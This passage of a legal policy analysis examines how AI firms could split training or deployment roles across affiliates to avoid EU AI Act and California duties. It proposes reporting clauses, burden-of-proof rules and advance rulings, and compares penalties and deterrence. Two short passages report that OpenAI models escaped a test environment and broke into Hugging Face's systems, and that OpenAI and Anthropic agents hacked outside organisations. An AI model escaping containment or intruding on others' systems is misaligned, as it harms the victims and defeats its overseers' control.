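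Registration would reveal only half of a split product like Parent's CV formatter and TuneCo's table sorter. Parent would probably register its program as a narrow procedural tool, while TuneCo would claim that its program is not on the high-risk list and register nothing. Firms that claim to be only deployers usually register nothing either. The register will also contain few entries until December 2027, when Article 6 begins to apply to the listed uses.

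The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers of general-purpose models to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that they will. If a provider does not, the Commission can still designate the model. But when one developer stops training at 0.9×10^25 FLOP and another company continues it, neither sends a notice if each counts only its own run.

California's SB 53 requires incident reports, but a report need not identify which company trained the model or who can withdraw it. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees of a frontier developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover the lawyers and finance staff who design a restructuring, or the engineers at TrainCo and TuneCo if neither company counts as a frontier developer. California's general whistleblower law protects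 any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but lawful avoidance is not a breach.

Even serious incidents can reach regulators late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post.

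### A duty to report changes of role

Existing notices mostly come from firms that accept they have a duty, so they miss firms that have restructured to avoid one. A legislator could add a clause like this:

> If a firm stops being the provider or developer of a model or system, or arranges for another firm to do part of the training, it must tell the regulator within 30 days who now performs each duty, who can change or withdraw the model or system, and what rights it has kept. Until it does, it owes the duties it would have had if it had kept the role and done the work itself.

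Parent would have to report its rights over TrainCo and the two companies' training compute. The regulator could then ask within weeks why TrainCo stopped at 0.8×10^26 FLOP, while the records were still fresh and the group had saved little.

The last sentence of the clause gives Parent a reason to report even without a separate fine. It also covers cases where a new holder does not know it has the duties.

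The reporting duty needs limits, or every software reseller would have to file forms. For models, it could apply only when the combined training compute exceeds half the statutory threshold, which would cover Parent's arrangement but leave out almost all fine-tuning. If twenty agencies rebrand a provider's high-risk system, the provider could file one list of their names. The regulator should keep the reports confidential, since they would reveal commercial plans, and state, much as DAC6 does, that receiving a report does not mean approving the arrangement.

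### The AI Office's enforcement procedure

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he has seen the requests from their side.

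The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how a case against a model provider proceeds:

1. The Commission can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. This can include the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, with the same level of access that employees have.
2. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.
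3. It opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings.
4. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the evidence.
5. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if the provider gave misleading information.

The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court. The access powers could help settle who controls a model, because system permissions show whose staff can alter the weights.

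The July amendments, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), also give the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose provider, or another provider in the same "undertaking", developed the underlying model. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies, and a parent belongs to the same unit as any subsidiary over which it exercises decisive influence. Parent therefore could not change regulators by having TuneCo, which it owns outright, develop the model behind its system. If TrainCo developed the model, the AI Office might first have to prove that Parent exercises decisive influence over TrainCo.

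For these systems, officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a firm to preserve documents. They can also accept binding commitments instead of fining the firm. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. But the detailed procedure for these systems was still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. A former partner or customer may be the only outsider who knows how a group divided its work.

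The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The first big enforcement test of the EU AI Act concerns lab incidents, not restructuring. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it does not, developers will have a stronger reason to keep risky work in the testing stage.

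### Who has to prove what

A regulator normally has to prove that a firm owes a duty, but in a restructuring the firm holds nearly all the evidence, including board minutes, training logs and messages between the companies. If the regulator bears the whole burden of proof, Parent benefits from keeping poor records, because a missing explanation for the 0.8×10^26 stopping point counts in its favour. Shifting the burden to Parent gives it a reason to write the explanation down at the time.

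The AI Act already places the burden of proof on firms in one case. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but under Article 52 the Commission rejects the argument if the provider cannot substantiate it. Evidence from tax law also supports this approach, since general anti-avoidance clauses reduced avoidance most in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

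A firm that bears the burden of proof may be unable to prove a negative, such as that it had no plan to avoid the law, so the statute should ask it to prove things it can document, such as who approves a release and why a training run stopped. The regulator should first have to show that the arrangement reduced a duty and left the product much the same, so that firms do not have to justify every reorganisation.

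Fines need a different rule, because European courts can treat heavy fines as criminal, which brings in the presumption of innocence. A workable approach would let the regulator restore a duty if the firm cannot explain its arrangement, but require the regulator to prove fault before fining the firm. The AI Act already requires intent or negligence for fines on model providers.

### Advance rulings

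A firm that is unsure of its role should be able to ask about it before signing a contract. In the US, a taxpayer can pay the IRS for a private letter ruling on a planned transaction. The ruling binds the IRS towards that taxpayer if the facts in the request were accurate and complete. The IRS publishes the ruling without names, but other taxpayers cannot rely on it. American merger officials answer informal questions about whether a deal requires notification, and they publish many of the answers.

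Parent could describe its stake, board rights, option and planned training runs, and ask whether it would be the new model's developer. With a refusal, Parent would lose some legal fees and perhaps a few weeks, whereas an adverse decision three years later could bring a fine. A small agency that wants to adapt someone else's recruitment tool would benefit even more, because it cannot afford a long legal opinion. The AI Act gives neither firm a right to a binding ruling on its role.

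Private rulings can also become a way to grant favours. In 2014, leaked documents revealed that Luxembourg's tax authority had approved tax structures for more than 300 companies. An AI regulator should publish each ruling with the trade secrets removed, and it should refuse to answer a series of hypothetical questions from a firm trying to find out exactly where the rule stops applying. A ruling should lapse when the facts change, for instance if Parent exercises its option or begins to overrule TrainCo's directors. A firm that relied on a ruling that described its facts accurately should not be fined, even if a court later disagrees with the regulator.

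### Penalties compared

American tax law bases the penalty for a transaction without economic substance (one that fails the two-prong test) on the tax it saved, while AI laws set penalties as a fixed sum or a share of revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What the size depends on |
|---|---|---|
| US tax: no economic substance | 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if undisclosed | The tax saved |
| AI Act: banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Turnover of the undertaking |
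| AI Act: most duties on systems | €15 million or 3% | Turnover of the undertaking |
| AI Act: duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Turnover of the provider |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Severity; only large frontier developers pay |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Whether it is the first violation |

The AI Act normally caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. But small and medium-sized firms face the lower figure for breaches concerning AI systems, and the July amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. If an independent agency with €2 million in turnover puts its name on a developer's recruitment tool, its maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is 3% of turnover, or €60,000. A developer too large for this relief would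 have faced a maximum of at least €15 million. The new fines on developers for failing to help the agency only partly close this gap, because they apply to a lack of cooperation, not to faults in the tool.

The AI Act's wording on turnover may also leave a gap. Article 99, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", which can mean the whole group. The European Commission's *Article 101*, on model providers, refers to "their" turnover. A provider with little revenue and a rich parent could argue that only its own revenue counts. The Commission might persuade a court otherwise, but a drafter can avoid the dispute by writing "undertaking" in both articles.

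The American tax penalty is strict. Preng and colleagues explain that good faith is generally no defence and that a taxpayer must usually disclose the transaction with the tax return to avoid the 40% rate. LexBlog reports that the Tenth Circuit imposed the 40% rate on Liberty Global. But strictness matters less if officials seldom use the penalty, and Bloomberg Law's *Economic Substance Doctrine, Penalty Lie in Wait for Taxpayers* (2025) says that the IRS still rarely used it and publishes no separate figures on how often it succeeds.

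The lower penalty rate also gives taxpayers little incentive to disclose a scheme. A taxpayer who loses must pay the tax plus the penalty, which together come to 1.2 times the tax saved if the taxpayer disclosed the scheme and 1.4 times if not. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected bill only if it raises the chance of losing by less than a sixth (1.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.17). If an undisclosed scheme has a 30% chance of failing, disclosing it saves money on average only if that chance stays below 35%. Most taxpayers would expect a larger increase after telling the IRS where to look, which is why the separate penalty for failing to report matters.

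An AI law should not copy the rule against good-faith defences while the law's roles are new and few courts have interpreted them. The model general clause is fairer because it allows fines only against firms that concealed an arrangement or ignored the regulator's notice.

### California's clause on corporate form

A large fine achieves little if the company that owes it has no money. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, addressed this directly. Section 22606 of the enrolled text, the version that reached the governor, told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliates jointly liable if two things were true:

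- in setting up their corporate structure, the affiliates had purposely and unreasonably taken steps to limit or avoid liability;
- as a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or a court order to stop the violation.

Under joint liability, the state could collect the whole sum from any of the affiliates. The bill also voided contracts in which a developer shifted its liability to customers in return for access to its products.

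Without such a clause, American courts rarely hold a parent company liable for what its subsidiary does. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it controls the company that runs a factory, but can be liable in its own right if it runs the factory's polluting operations. This test defines a role by what a company does, and a court can apply it without disregarding the subsidiary's separate legal status.

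The clause in SB 1047 would have done little about Parent's arrangement. Unless TrainCo had spent the $200 million it raised, the state could collect a fine from it, so the structure would not frustrate recovery. The clause would work better against a group that trained a model in a company with no assets. Even then, the state would first have to show that some company had broken a duty, because the clause made affiliates share liability for a violation. If no company counts as the new model's developer under the statute, there may be no violation. SB 53 contains no similar clause. A legislator who revives the clause should pair it with a definition that covers whoever controls the model, so that Parent has to do the safety work and not just pay when it isn't done.

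### Whether the fines deter

A fine deters a firm that cares only about money if the size of the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain from avoidance. The group's gain over three years is $8 million. Most of its savings come from California's duties, so the calculation applies the AI Act's fines as if California had adopted them, and treats the euro and the dollar as equal.

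Three percent of Parent's $620 million revenue is $18.6 million. The fine deters if

chance of being caught > $8 million ÷ $18.6 million ≈ 43%.

If only TrainCo's revenue counts, 3% is $0.9 million, so the €15 million maximum applies and the chance of detection must exceed about 53% to make avoidance unprofitable. SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so the group would still be $7 million ahead even if the regulator were certain to catch it.

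In these figures, the group keeps its savings even if it is caught. If the law also made it repay the $8 million gain, the chance of detection needed to deter avoidance would fall to the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the fine.

| Maximum penalty | Chance needed if the group keeps its gain | Chance needed if it must repay the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $18.6 million (3% of Parent's revenue) | 43% | 30% |
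| €15 million (only TrainCo's revenue counts) | 53% | 35% |
| $1 million (one SB 53 violation) | No chance is high enough | 89% |
| $12 million (twelve SB 53 violations) | 67% | 40% |

The last row covers a hypothetical case in which the group failed to send the state twelve quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and each missing summary counted as a violation. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, and a court might treat the missing summaries as one continuing failure. A drafter can resolve this by setting a penalty for each day or each missing document.

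The calculation assumes the maximum fine, but the actual fine could be smaller. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and a company that has obeyed the letter of an unclear law has a good argument for a small one. If Parent kept its savings and expected a fine of less than 43% of the maximum, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the customers, government contracts or investors Parent might lose if the arrangement became public.

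Nobody knows how likely a regulator is to detect such an arrangement. If the chance were 20% and the group kept its savings, the fine would have to exceed $40 million, or about 6.5% of Parent's revenue. At 10%, it would have to exceed $80 million, about 13% of revenue and well above the AI Act's highest percentage. A reporting duty that raised the chance to 50% would lower the necessary fine to $16 million, which is within the existing 3% maximum. A lower fine would also be less likely to ruin a firm that misread the law in good faith.

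A sales ban can cost a firm more than a fine. If the new model brought in a tenth of Parent's revenue, or $62 million a year, a three-month ban would cost Parent about $15.5 million in sales. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, while under SB 53 California's attorney general can seek only civil penalties. The threat of a ban would put the most pressure on firms that depend on a single product, so a regulator should reserve it for cases where nobody is performing the safety duties and the model may be dangerous.
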